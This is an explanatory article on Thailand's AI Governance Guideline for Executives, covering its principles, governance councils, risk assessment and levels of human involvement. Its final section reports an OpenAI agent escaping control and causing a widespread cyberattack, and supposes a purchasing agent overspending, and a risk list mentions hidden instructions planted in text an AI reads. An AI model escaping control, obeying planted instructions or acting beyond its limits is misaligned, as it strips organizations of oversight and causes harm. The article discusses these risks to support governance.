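# Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executives

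## Where the guideline came from and the principles it applies

The AI Governance Guideline for Executives is a voluntary guide for people who lead organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in Thailand. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, published it in 2023. The guideline deals more with managing AI than with engineering it. It covers who in an organization is accountable for an AI system, which uses are worth their risks, and how to supervise a system once customers, patients or staff depend on it. A specialist unit within ETDA wrote the guideline with help from Thai and foreign experts, according to OpenGov Asia's *Thailand's AI Governance Transformation* (2023). ETDA promoted it to executives in a press release of August 28, 2023, which DataGuidance summarized in *Thailand*.

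### ETDA and the Center

ETDA oversees digital business in Thailand, and its AI unit opened in 2022 as the AI Governance Clinic. In keeping with ETDA's role, the Government Public Relations Department's *AI Governance Clinic (AIGC)* presented AI governance as a way to build confidence in electronic transactions and, over the longer term, to reassure foreign investors. The unit was to write a governance framework that suited Thailand and was consistent with international policy, advise organizations, publish research, and build a network of experts. It began with medicine and public health, where practitioners already used AI for screening, diagnosis and treatment.

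ETDA later renamed the unit the AI Governance Center (AIGC, or the Center). In 2026 it announced another new name, the AI Governance Practice Center, as Thailand4 reported in *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026*. ETDA's page about the Center lists about twenty expert fellows and an international advisory panel, with members from the Technical University of Munich, the University of Zurich, Harvard and elsewhere. One fellow, Supaporn Kiattisin of Mahidol University, is the first-listed author of the ethics guideline on which the 2023 guideline is based.

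### The gap the guideline was meant to fill

*AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025), Thai officials' entry in the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the sequence of events. In 2021 the cabinet approved the Thailand AI Ethics Guideline, the ministry's statement of six ethical principles. In 2022 the government established a National AI Committee under the prime minister, the cabinet approved a national AI strategy and action plan for 2022 to 2027, and ETDA opened the clinic. The guideline for executives followed in 2023. ETDA's English presentation of the guideline, *Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executive*, lists the national plan's five areas: ethical, legal and social implications; infrastructure; human capability; technology and innovation; and promotion. The Center works mainly in the first area.

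In the same database entry, officials admit that the ethics guideline had existed since 2021 but its use remained limited, and that they wanted something "more practical and easily understandable" for leaders. They give no figures or cause for the limited use, but the admission carries some weight because it concerns the government's own document.

The length and detail of the earlier text make the problem plausible. *Thailand AI Ethics Guideline* (Kiattisin, Chansutthirangkun and colleagues, 2020) runs to more than a hundred pages and sets out both principles and a three-step method. An organization first chooses which principles to pursue, identifies its role (regulator, developer or provider, or user), and sets a target maturity level from 0 to 5. It then looks up the matching entries among 39 components. Finally, it carries out the activities under each component and tracks the metrics.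 The legal compliance component alone has four activities at three different maturity levels and four metrics, including the number of business processes the organization has confirmed as compliant. An executive who only wanted to know who should approve a customer chatbot would have had to work through a lot of material.

The 2023 guideline supplements the ethics guideline and leaves the six principles unchanged. It gives leaders a short set of management tasks, whereas the ethics guideline catalogues processes for everyone.

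### Legal status

Officials classify the guideline as non-binding in its OECD database entry and describe it as something for leaders to follow voluntarily. An organization that ignores it faces no penalty. The Center said the same of its next publication, the *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* (2024), which extends the 2023 guideline to systems that produce text, images and other content. An organization that ignores all or part of the later guideline breaks no law.

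Other laws apply regardless of the guideline. Bangkok Post's *Ins and outs of AI governance* mentions the personal data law, intellectual property rights and the Computer Crime Act as grounds for liability when AI causes harm. A hospital whose chatbot reveals a patient's records could therefore face a claim under the data law.

Thai officials chose this soft approach deliberately. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, told the newspaper that the technology was changing fast and that too much regulation could disrupt the businesses growing around it. In The Nation's *Does Thailand Need to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, Chaichana Mitrpant of ETDA warned that badly timed rules might "abort the technology before it is born". Chaichana also conceded that Thai authorities lacked experience with AI and preferred to watch what developed countries did first. The guideline dates from 2023,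 when officials were still cautious about regulation. By June 2025, Sak was arguing that Thailand needed an AI law, as Leesa-nguansuk reported in *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (2025).

### The six principles

The principles come from the ethics guideline, and Kiattisin and colleagues illustrate them with cases from Thailand and abroad. Most of the examples below are theirs.

The first principle is competitiveness and sustainable development. People should build and use AI for the lasting benefit of humans, society, the economy and the environment, and to make the country and its region more competitive in a fair way. PharmaSafe, a Thai phone app, is a good example. Medical staff photograph a pill that has lost its label, and the app suggests what it might be. The hospital has to throw away medicine it can't identify.

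The second principle is laws, ethics and international standards. It covers respect for privacy, dignity, liberties and human rights. Under this principle, people should also stay in charge of decisions, and nobody should use AI to determine a person's fate. PharmaSafe is an example here too, since its software only suggests what a pill might be, and medical staff decide together which one it is.

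Under the principle of transparency and accountability, people should be able to explain what an AI system does, trace how it reached a result and find the cause of a failure. Everyone involved, from researcher to user, is responsible for the effects that fall within their own duties. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, lacked this transparency. Its maker treated the algorithm as a trade secret, so defendants could not examine how their scores were calculated.

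The security and privacy principle covers protection against attack and misuse of personal data, along with some way for humans to step in. In 2018, for example, attackers broke into a chatbot supplier's system and accessed more than 100,000 card records of customers of the retailer Sears and Delta Air Lines. Under the same principle, governments should cooperate to avoid a race to build lethal autonomous weapons, which is an odd item in a document that a retailer or a clinic might use.

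The fairness principle covers diversity, the reduction of bias and the avoidance of monopoly, with particular attention to disadvantaged groups. For example, Sertis, an AI company in Thailand, trained its face recognition to work for people who wear beards or head coverings.

The last of the six principles is reliability, which means that results should be accurate and reproducible, the data should be sound, and users should have a quick way to report faults. In a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's face recognition tool wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with other people's arrest photographs. A police force that relied on such matches could detain the wrong person.

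### How the principles compare with the OECD's

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five are values for anyone who builds or runs AI, and five are recommendations to governments. The table compares the five values with the Thai principles. It uses the 2019 wording because the Thai guideline predates the revision.

| OECD value (2019) | Closest Thai principle | How far they match |
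|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Competitiveness and sustainable development | Close on well-being and the environment; Thailand adds competitiveness |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Laws, ethics and international standards; fairness; part of security and privacy | Both include human rights, dignity, privacy and fairness; only the OECD names democratic values |
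| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and accountability | Both include explanation; the OECD adds information that lets affected people challenge an outcome |
| Robustness, security and safety | Security and privacy; reliability | Close, though Thailand splits the matter in two and adds autonomous weapons |
| Accountability | Transparency and accountability | Close; in both, responsibility depends on each party's role |

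Competitiveness is the clearest Thai addition. None of the five OECD values treats a country's competitive position as an ethical aim, although the OECD's recommendations to governments cover investment in AI research and support for the industry. Kiattisin and colleagues put economic and ethical aims under one heading. They explain the economic aim by tying their guideline to Thailand's national strategy for 2018 to 2037, which calls for using digital technology, data and AI to strengthen the country's industries and services.

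The Thai guideline and the OECD principles are closer on human rights than their headings suggest. The Thai principle "Laws, ethics and international standards" includes human rights, dignity and liberties in its first clause, though its title suggests a focus on compliance. However, none of the six Thai principles mentions democratic values, and law appears as something to comply with. This difference would matter most where the law itself was the problem. If a government lawfully used AI to monitor its critics, the organization that supplied the system could show that it had complied with the law, and an opponent would have to rely on the human rights clause alone. The OECD widened the contrast in 2024 by moving the rule of law, human rights and democratic values into the title of its second principle.

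There is a smaller difference over transparency. The OECD's wording is about people harmed by an AI system who want to contest the result. Kiattisin and colleagues' glossary defines transparency mainly as the ability to explain past events so that a supervising authority can check them. They include a complaints channel for users, but they place it under reliability, as a way to improve the system.

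There is limited documentary evidence that this likeness comes from borrowing. The OECD's 2019 recommendation is the first entry in the Thai guideline's reference list, so the drafters evidently knew it, but no footnote connects it to any of the six principles. The notes to those pages mostly document incidents and news stories. The reference list also includes the Beijing AI Principles, the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Dubai's principles, a proposed framework from Singapore and three publications by Microsoft.

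Some of those are closer in wording to the Thai guideline than the OECD text is. Under reliability, the guideline includes the English phrases "Reliability and Reproducibility" and "Quality and integrity of data", which are both headings in the European guidelines. Fairness, reliability, privacy and security, transparency and accountability are also all among Microsoft's principles. The guideline most likely draws on a common set of ideas from 2018 and 2019, to which the OECD was one contributor.

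The link between the OECD and the guideline for executives is even weaker. ETDA's English presentation includes the six Thai principles and refers to risk management frameworks from the American standards institute NIST and the international standards body ISO, but it does not mention the OECD. On this evidence, any OECD influence came through the ethics guideline. The Center claims in its database entry, *AI Governance Center* (2025), to align Thailand with global standards and contribute to OECD work on AI governance, but these claims are about the institution and do not show where any particular passage came from.

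Bangkok Post reports that Thailand's guidelines were inspired by the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. That may be true of the 2023 guideline, but it can hardly be true of the six principles, because the ethics text dates from 2020 and UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021. Drafts were circulating before then, but the only UNESCO item in the Thai reference list is a 2019 report on gender gaps in digital skills, cited for its criticism of voice assistants that have female voices by default. The principles and the recommendation agree on points such as human rights and fairness, but it is safer to call this resemblance than influence.

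### From principles to management

The six principles alone may not tell an organization what to do in practice, so ETDA's presentation places them within a wider account of responsible AI. In this account, the organization achieves its business objectives, complies with the AI ethics principles, keeps risks within its risk appetite (the amount of risk it decides to accept in pursuit of its aims), and complies with the relevant laws and regulations.

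A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, for example, would check whether the system speeds up lending or reduces losses, whether it treats applicants fairly and staff can explain a refusal, whether wrong refusals stay below the board's limit, and whether the bank handles applicants' data lawfully. These aims can conflict. More personal data might improve the predictions but make a leak more harmful to applicants. The presentation does not rank the four elements, so the bank's leaders have to settle such conflicts themselves, within the law. They have the most discretion over risk appetite, since each organization sets its own.

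The guideline divides the work into three components. AI governance structure covers a governing council, staff roles and staff training. AI strategy covers choosing where to use AI and managing the risks. AI operation covers supervising each system throughout its life, communicating with users and receiving their feedback.

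## How an organization should assign responsibility and supervise AI

ETDA's English presentation condenses the structure and operation components into a few slides, mostly short lists and examples, so organizations have to work out much of the detail themselves.

### The AI governance council

An AI governance council at the top directs, monitors and evaluates the organization's use of AI. It includes at least one senior executive, plus executives or representatives from the relevant teams, such as legal, compliance, business and technical staff. The senior executive needs the authority to set direction, make decisions and provide resources. This is probably the most useful membership rule, because a specialist may notice that a system treats some customers unfairly, but usually only someone at the top can delay a launch or pay for better data.

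The organization can add outsiders if it needs them, either regulators or experts in the field where it applies AI. It can also give the whole job to an existing body, such as an ethics board or the team that handles governance, risk and compliance. A bank with a risk committee could put AI on the agenda and add a data scientist to the committee.

The council works in a cycle of direction, monitoring and evaluation. Direction means setting the AI strategy, establishing policies and procedures, and managing risks in line with the organization's risk appetite. In monitoring, the council checks whether AI is achieving what the organization wanted, performs well, and conforms to policy, ethics principles and law, and whether the risks are still acceptable. In evaluation, the council looks more broadly at effectiveness, impact and sustainability, including how well the governance mechanisms work,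 and tells staff and stakeholders what it plans to improve.

Monitoring tracks how an AI system performs, while evaluation examines how well the organization supervises it. If a supermarket chain uses AI to forecast demand, monitoring might show that the forecasts for fresh food have been getting worse since spring. Evaluation might show that the council received the monthly report too late to act.

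The presentation does not specify how often a council should meet, how it should settle disagreements or what result should make it halt a system. Each organization has to write those rules, and a council without them may end up arguing about its powers during an incident.

### Roles and training

Below the council's membership, the presentation divides staff duties into two levels. People at the strategic level approve strategies, goals, policies and procedures, decide on the use of AI, ensure compliance with internal and external requirements, and oversee risk controls. People at the implementation level draw up the AI roadmap, design solutions, manage data, build, test and deploy models, monitor performance, and put security measures in place.

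Under this division, the engineers who build a system do not also approve it. However, it leaves out the many people who neither approve nor build a tool but rely on it every day. AIGC's generative AI guideline partly fills this gap. Its examples of user duties are to check an AI system's output before using it and to report errors to a supervisor. In one of its scenarios, a bank's marketing department writes credit card advertisements with AI, and its staff are responsible for checking the text before customers see it.

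Training covers business, technology and compliance. The business subjects include the basics of AI, project management and using AI to change how an organization works. The technology subjects include data management, statistics, programming, machine learning and infrastructure. The compliance subjects include AI and data governance, roles and responsibilities, legal and ethical implications, and risk management.

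The slides list these subjects as examples without matching them to jobs. AIGC later advised fitting training to each person's duties, which seems right. A lawyer on the council, for example, needs to know enough about machine learning to ask how a supplier tested its model, but does not need to program one. Executives have had their own courses. In September 2023 the Center's experts spoke at a training program on AI governance that ICT Mahidol, the computing faculty of Mahidol University, organized with its partners in a project on AI-based medical diagnosis.

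### The AI lifecycle

The presentation divides the life of an AI system into seven stages. In solution design, staff work out what the system should do and how it will fit into existing work. They then prepare the data, build the model (the part of the system that learns from the data and produces results) and deploy the system. Afterward, they monitor its performance, evaluate whether it serves the organization's objectives and eventually retire it. The council governs all seven stages, so its responsibility continues after it approves a launch.

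The slides contain no tests for moving from one stage to the next. AIGC's generative AI guideline gives a little more detail. It calls for current, good-quality data in a suitable format, safeguards against errors in the design, and thorough testing for as long as the organization uses the system. It also lists failure to meet the organization's goals as a reason to retire a system. An organization can apply that test only if it wrote the goals down at the design stage.

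### Duties to users

An organization that offers an AI service should publish its policies on AI use, security and privacy. It should explain how to use the system, what the system can and cannot do, and the possible consequences of its decisions. It should also tell users when AI is in use, give them a procedure for stopping AI functions "if allowed", and provide a channel for giving feedback and reporting problems and errors.

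The words "if allowed" give the organization a lot of discretion, because the presentation does not specify who gives permission or on what grounds. A shop could easily let customers switch off product recommendations, but a bank would have good reason not to let them switch off fraud detection.

Feedback on an AI system is useful only if the organization acts on it. In another of AIGC's scenarios, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about pay and benefits invents some answers and reveals other people's personal information. The proposed remedy includes a button that lets employees mark answers right or wrong, after which the organization looks for the cause of the wrong answers and improves the system. It also includes tighter control over which data the chatbot can access, because feedback cannot undo a disclosure once a colleague has read, for example, an employee's performance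 review.

### An illustration: a hospital adopts a tool for reading scans

Medicine is a natural test of the guideline because the Center began its work there. The Center launched with two health departments and the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC) as partners, according to The Story Thailand's *ETDA launches AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) with partners in healthcare sector* (2022). The presentation also uses AI that helps doctors diagnose disease as its example of a system in which people make all the decisions.

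Thai hospitals already use such tools. Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok developed a program that interprets chest X-rays in under ten seconds. According to Siriraj Hospital's *Siriraj Develops AI Technology for Medical Imaging with Over 95% Accuracy*, doctors have used it for more than 500,000 patients, and the Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand has certified its accuracy. The Nation's *Siriraj's AI reads chest X-rays with 95% accuracy, used in 500,000 cases* reports that Siriraj has passed the program on to more than 145 public hospitals. Like many organizations the guideline addresses, those hospitals are responsible for using a system that someone else built.

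The hospital and its decisions in the following table are imaginary. The hospital adopts a ready-made program that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays. Its council consists of the deputy director, a lawyer, the head of outpatient services, the head of IT and a senior radiologist.

| Stage | What staff do | What the council decides |
|---|---|---|
| Solution design | Radiologists and IT staff define the task and compare products | Whether the benefit justifies the cost and risk; that a doctor must read every scan |
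| Data preparation | Staff collect old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and remove patients' names | Whether the hospital may lawfully use these records, and who may see them |
| Model building | The supplier builds the model; radiologists test it on the old X-rays | How many missed abnormalities are too many; whether the supplier has explained enough |
| Deployment | One clinic tries the program, and its doctors learn where it tends to fail | Whether to extend it to other clinics |
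| Monitoring | Staff count missed findings, false alarms and cases in which doctors overrule the program | Whether to continue, restrict or pause its use |
| Evaluation | Radiologists compare waiting times and missed diagnoses with earlier figures | Whether patients are better off, and whether the hospital's own checks worked |
| Retirement | IT staff disconnect the program and keep the records that doctors need | When to stop, and what will replace it |

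Some of these decisions depend on rules from outside the hospital. Before approving the design, the lawyer would read the Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's 2026 recommendations on the scope of AI in diagnostic radiology, which begin by stating that such uses must not breach statute law. At the model stage, the council would want an explanation of how the program reaches its results, but it may not get a full one. ETDA's introduction to medical AI for health professionals discusses "black box" models, whose workings are hard to explain, and the doubts they raise about who is accountable for a medical decision.

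A program with a high accuracy figure would still need monitoring. If it were right 95% of the time, it would misread 25,000 of 500,000 scans. Its accuracy could also fall. Suppose the hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the program starts to miss small nodules on that machine's images. The radiologists would notice the pattern and report it, and the council could suspend the program for that machine while the supplier investigated.

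The main safeguard is the rule that a doctor reads every scan, but it is hard to maintain from the start because hospitals adopt these tools partly to cope with a shortage of radiologists. Bangkok Hospital's *Enhancing the accuracy of chest X-ray diagnosis using Artificial Intelligence innovation AI* cites that shortage as background to choosing Inspectra CXR, a ready-made program that assists its physicians. A tired doctor with a long queue may glance at the program's result and agree with it. The imaginary hospital's council should therefore look at how often doctors overrule the program. If they almost never do, either the program is excellent or doctors are not really checking its results.

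The presentation's duties are mostly owed to users, and the user of this program is the doctor, since patients never touch it. A narrow reading of the guideline would let the hospital brief its doctors and publish a general policy without telling patients anything more. The sensible course is to treat patients as users too. In a notice in the X-ray room, the hospital could tell them that software helps to read the images, that it can miss disease or raise false alarms, and that a doctor makes the diagnosis. The hospital could also explain how it protects the images, how to ask for a reading without the software, and whom to contact about a suspected mistake.

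### Independence, redress and small organizations

As the presentation describes it, the council evaluates its own decisions, because it sets the policies, monitors whether staff follow them and judges whether the arrangement works. Much of its information comes from the implementation staff, who built or installed the system and may be reluctant to report that it is failing. Outside members could help, but they are optional. A regulator who joins the council may later have to investigate a decision he or she helped make.

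The guideline is flexible enough to let an organization correct this. The imaginary hospital could ask its internal auditors, or a radiologist from another hospital, to carry out the yearly evaluation. But the organizations that most need an outside opinion are the least likely to ask for one. GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* reports that ETDA has proposed making AI governance guidelines compulsory for state agencies. That could oblige public hospitals to set up councils, but those councils could still evaluate their own work.

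The presentation does not mention independent audit either. Slides leave things out, so this is weak evidence about the full Thai guideline, but ETDA seems to have treated the assessment of AI systems as a separate project. NECTEC's 2022 report for ETDA, *รายงานการศึกษารูปแบบการทำงานของเทคโนโลยีปัญญาประดิษฐ์*, contains draft criteria for assessing how AI programs work. Certification by a professional body, such as Siriraj obtained, is another outside check, but it covers the program's accuracy, not whether doctors at another hospital read the scans properly.

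The lack of redress is a more serious gap for patients. A feedback channel lets someone report a mistake but does not entitle them to a reply, a correction or money. The presentation does not mention compensation, and it mentions the possibility of remedying harm only as one factor in deciding how closely people should control a system. If both the program and the doctor missed a tumor, the patient would have to rely on the hospital's complaints procedure or on the general law.

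*จริยธรรมกับAI* (2025), a slide presentation on AI ethics, outlines a draft law on AI innovation that includes a compensation fund and the certification of testers. Neither helps patients while the law is still a draft. Meanwhile, a hospital could go beyond the presentation's recommendations by promising a second reading within a few days of a complaint. It could also store the program's output with the patient's file so that a reviewer can see whether the software, the doctor or both were wrong.

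Small organizations have trouble finding people for the council. A ten-person travel agency has no compliance department and probably no data scientist. The presentation sets a minimum membership but lets the council's composition vary with the organization's size and staffing, and it does not specify how far below the minimum a small firm may go. The most workable reading is that the firm must cover the council's functions, but one person can cover several. The owner could make the decisions, the sales manager could speak for the business, and an outside lawyer could check the privacy terms once a year.

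Anyone can download the guideline, and OpenGov Asia reports that ETDA encourages organizations to consult the Center's expert fellows. But the news items on ETDA's page about the Center mostly name large organizations, including Chulalongkorn University's medical faculty, the insurer Thai Life and the industrial group SCG. These items show that the Center gives advice and training, but not that a travel agency could get much of its time.

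A firm that only buys AI has less to do, since its supplier prepares most of the data and builds the model. AIGC's generative AI guideline calls such a firm an adopter. It distinguishes adopters from customizers, which adapt an existing model, often with their own data, and makers, which build one from scratch. Adopters should focus on understanding the ready-made product. Like other firms, they should also check outside tools, models and datasets against their own risk policy and track how well these perform.

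That is harder for a small customer. A large hospital group can demand test results from a supplier before signing a contract, but a travel agency that pays a monthly subscription for a chatbot usually has to accept the standard terms. The agency can still test the chatbot on fifty real customer questions before launch, tell customers that they are talking to software, read a sample of the conversations every week, and cancel the subscription if the answers are bad.

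## How an organization should choose uses of AI and manage their risks

The guideline's second component, AI strategy, covers what an organization wants to use AI for and how much risk it will accept in return. ETDA's English presentation deals with both in four slides.

### The four strategy steps

An organization first identifies areas where AI can add value. It then ranks the possible uses by importance and readiness, develops a data strategy to support them, and finally draws up a roadmap and builds a prototype.

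Suppose a company runs buses between Bangkok and the provinces. When its managers look for uses for AI, they should consider the benefits, the fit with the company's goals, and the likely limitations. The candidates might be software that forecasts how many seats each route needs, a chatbot that answers passengers' questions, and a camera that warns drowsy drivers.

The camera is the most important because it could prevent a crash. But the company has no recordings to test it with, and the drivers may object to a camera in the cab. Seat forecasting matters less, but the company already has six years of ticket sales data and an analyst who knows it well. The presentation gives no rule for weighing importance against readiness, and a company that always favored readiness could spend years on easy projects. A sensible roadmap would be to start with the forecasts and spend the same year negotiating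 with the drivers and collecting test recordings.

The data strategy would cover what information each use needs and what is wrong with the information the company has. Ticket sales, for example, leave out people who found the bus full, so forecasts from sales alone would underestimate demand on the busiest routes. Once the analyst had allowed for that, the company could try a prototype on one route for three months and compare its forecasts with those of the employee who plans the timetable now.

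The presentation covers risk management after these four steps, which is a little late, because managers might already have promised the camera to the board by the time it was on the roadmap. One overview slide puts business value next to AI-related risk, so ETDA probably meant leaders to weigh the two together, and the ranking step is the natural place to do that.

### The three tools

The guideline comes with three tools: an AI readiness assessment, an AI use case canvas and a risk assessment. The presentation does not include their questions, but their purposes are fairly clear.

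The readiness assessment evaluates the whole organization. Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) describes ETDA's current version, the AI Readiness Scan, as a way for organizations to assess their own readiness for AI. The bus company would presumably have to consider its staff, data, equipment and budget.

The canvas covers a single use of AI. In business planning, a canvas is usually a one-page form with a box for each part of an idea, such as the problem, the users, the data and the expected benefit. Filling one in for the chatbot might show that people had not agreed whether it should sell tickets or only answer questions.

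AIGC's 2024 generative AI guideline recommends assessing each risk by both its likelihood and its impact, which is the usual approach. For example, giving passengers a wrong departure time is more likely than leaking their identity card numbers, but the leak would be much worse.

All three tools collect information, but someone still has to decide what result is good enough.

### Risks and risk appetite

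ETDA describes risk assessment as looking for "uncertainties or opportunities that may not align with objectives" and analyzing the harm AI could do to individuals, organizations and society. The organization then controls the risks throughout the AI lifecycle to keep them within its risk appetite.

The presentation gives six examples of risks: cyberattack, privacy, fairness and non-discrimination, data quality, non-compliance, and trust and reputation. These overlap a good deal. If attackers stole the bus company's passenger records, the company would face a cyberattack, a privacy problem, damage to its reputation and possibly a breach of the law. An organization that scored each risk separately could count the same event four times. A hurried manager could also easily treat the examples as a checklist and overlook physical injury, which is not listed but is the main risk of the drowsiness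 camera.

For a fuller method, ETDA points to two international frameworks that organizations can adapt. One is the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST, the American standards institute, published in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. "Map" means establishing what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" means analyzing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding which risks to deal with and how. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities that support the other three.

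The other framework is ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023. ETDA notes that it adds details about AI to ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. Under ISO 31000, an organization sets its risk criteria, then identifies, analyzes, evaluates and treats its risks, and keeps reviewing the results.

The presentation does not reproduce either framework's method. Some of its wording is close to ISO 31000's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and to NIST's distinction among harm to people, organizations and ecosystems. The slides recommend using both frameworks but do not credit any particular passage to either.

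Both frameworks also leave the organization to decide how much risk to accept. NIST's framework does not prescribe a tolerance, and under ISO 31000 the organization sets its own criteria. ETDA's slides contain no scoring scale and no threshold above which a use should stop. If the drowsiness camera missed one episode in twenty, the bus company would have to decide whether that was acceptable. It might reasonably compare the camera with what happens now, when no one warns the driver.

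ETDA could have offered sample scores without making them compulsory. SEC Thailand's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework and Handbook* (2026), written for the capital market, includes sample criteria for scoring risks.

### Three levels of human involvement

An organization can reduce a risk by giving people more control over the system. ETDA distinguishes three levels of control, with nearly the same names and definitions as Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, whose second edition appeared in 2020.

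| Level | Who decides | ETDA's example | Singapore's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People make all the decisions; AI only gives recommendations or information | AI helps doctors diagnose disease | AI suggests diagnoses and treatments to a doctor |
| Human-over-the-loop | AI can decide automatically, but people can intervene or stop it | A vision system inspects products, and staff can pause it if errors appear | Satellite navigation plans a route, and the driver can change it on the way |
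| Human-out-of-the-loop | AI decides automatically, and people cannot intervene or stop it | A chatbot, or product recommendations based on customers' behavior | Product recommendations based on customers' profiles |

ETDA suggests four criteria for choosing a level of human involvement: the level of risk, the severity of the possible consequences, whether the organization can remedy the harm, and whether a person can feasibly intervene. The criteria can conflict, and the presentation does not rank them. For example, an automatic emergency brake on a bus can cause serious and permanent injuries, which favors human control, but it has to act before a person could approve anything. Here the company has to choose the level based on feasibility, and it should make up for the missing human check by testing the brake much more before putting it into service.

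Singapore's framework has similar criteria. It starts from the probability and severity of harm, and also considers whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is practical. Both governments also call the middle level "human-over-the-loop", while many writers call it "human-on-the-loop". Thai drafters knew other Singaporean work, since the 2020 ethics guideline lists a proposed framework from Singapore among its references, and AIGC's 2024 guideline lists Singapore's separate framework for generative AI. Thailand therefore probably borrowed the three levels from Singapore, but the presentation does not cite a source for them.

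The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) uses the same three levels in its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The guide came out in 2024, so the Thai guideline of 2023 cannot have taken the levels from the finished text. Its definitions still apply in the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, in which ASEAN also calls for human accountability and control in the design, development and deployment of generative AI. On that view, someone is accountable for the decision to launch a system even if nobody can interrupt it.

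### What the generative AI guideline adds

AIGC's 2024 guideline keeps the three components but replaces the six example risks with twelve from NIST's profile of generative AI, a companion to the NIST framework.

Several of the twelve risks concern bad output. A system may produce false but believable statements (NIST calls this confabulation), dangerous or violent recommendations, obscene or abusive content, toxic or biased content, or material that infringes someone's intellectual property. Other risks come from people who misuse or attack the system. They might seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, spread false information, or use AI to find weaknesses in an organization's computers. They can also attack the AI itself, for example by hiding instructions in the text it processes. The remaining risks are leaks of personal data, environmental harm from training,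 unchecked material from other companies in the supply chain, and a poor division of work between people and AI, for example when staff trust its output too much.

AIGC took the list from NIST's April 2024 draft. NIST published the final version that July, a few months before the Thai guideline came out, and changed some headings. The Thai text leaves out biological weapons, although the English heading beside it includes them. These differences matter little to a bus company, but an organization that wants NIST's detailed advice should use the final version.

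AIGC then suggests nine measures:

- set rules and responsibilities for using generative AI
- keep checking that its use complies with the law
- train staff to use it ethically
- give people a role in the work so that they do not rely on AI too much
- have departments work together on risks
- govern the data that the system uses
- monitor, evaluate and improve the system
- check products and services from outside suppliers
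- protect the system against cyberattack

Which measures matter most depends partly on whether the organization is an adopter, a customizer or a maker. AIGC's example of an adopter is a marketing team that writes advertisements with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its example of a customizer is a customer service department whose chatbot looks up the company's product information and common questions before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A customizer can also train an existing model further on its own data. AIGC's example of a maker is an asset management company that builds a model specialized in finance and the Thai language to recommend financial products to customers.

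AIGC orders adopting, customizing and making AI by technical complexity, and the risks change with it. An adopter depends heavily on its supplier. A customizer gives the system access to the organization's records, so it has to decide which records the system may use for whom. A maker is responsible for nearly everything, including the data used to train the model.

### A chatbot that invents benefits

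AIGC's scenario of the human resources chatbot shows what can happen when a customizer gets that decision wrong. The chatbot described benefits that are not in the organization's documents, which AIGC classifies as confabulation, and used one employee's personal data to answer another, which AIGC classifies as a data privacy risk.

The remedies come from two of the nine measures: monitoring and improvement, and data governance. Besides the rating button and access controls, AIGC suggests technical changes such as RAG and clear rules about which kinds of data are suitable for the chatbot.

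The access controls are a stronger remedy than RAG. If the chatbot can retrieve only the records of the employee who is asking, it cannot look up a colleague's performance review. With RAG, the chatbot may still invent benefits, because a model can misread the right document or add to it. AIGC warns that generative AI may give different answers to the same question, so a correct answer in testing does not guarantee a correct one later.

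The 2023 presentation gives chatbots as an example of human-out-of-the-loop, which seems too lax for this case. By ETDA's own four criteria, a question about the office's opening hours needs no supervision, but a question about maternity pay does, because an employee may plan months of leave around the answer. The organization could remedy a mistake about pay by honoring the chatbot's answer, but it could not undo the disclosure of a colleague's salary. It isn't feasible for human resources staff to read every answer before it goes out, but they could take over questions about money or individual records.

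The best solution is to choose a level of human involvement for each task. The chatbot could answer general questions alone, quote the written policy on benefits, and pass anything about a particular person's entitlement to a member of staff. AIGC's bank scenario supports this approach, since staff accept or reject each advertisement, a form of human-in-the-loop. AIGC also recommends matching the level of human involvement to the risk and the possible harm. It does not apply that advice to the chatbot, because the remedies it proposes do not include a human check before an answer reaches an employee.

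Many chatbots before 2023 chose from answers that people had written in advance. Such a chatbot could give the wrong answer but could hardly invent a benefit, so ETDA's advice to leave it unsupervised made more sense then.

The definition of human-out-of-the-loop is also too strict to cover most chatbots, because it requires that people cannot stop the system, and almost any organization can switch its chatbot off. In practice, the level has to mean that nobody can intervene in time to prevent a particular answer.

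### AI agents

The three levels are even harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and choose most of the steps themselves. Suppose the bus company has an agent that buys tires. It compares prices, writes to suppliers, places an order and pays. A manager can stop it at any time, so it counts as human-over-the-loop. But if it takes two hundred steps overnight, the manager learns about them the next morning, too late to stop them.

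Moving the agent to human-in-the-loop would not necessarily help, because a manager who had to approve two hundred steps would soon stop reading them. It would be better to let the agent compare prices freely, record its messages, and require a person to approve payments. ETDA's question about whether harm can be remedied is useful here, since a manager can delete a draft order but may not be able to recover a payment.

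Levels for individual actions still don't account for harm that builds up over several actions. If a supplier is slow to reply, the agent might order the same tires from another, and then from three more. Each order could be within the spending limit for a single order, but the company could end up with five times as many tires as it needed. The company would also want a limit on total spending.

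Post Today reports a more serious failure, in which an OpenAI agent escaped control, leading to a widespread cyberattack. The article cites the attack as a reason for stronger AI governance and recommends that technology companies build systems to control, inspect and, in an emergency, halt AI. An organization that runs several agents should also monitor them as a group, because a supervisor who watches only one could miss what they do together.

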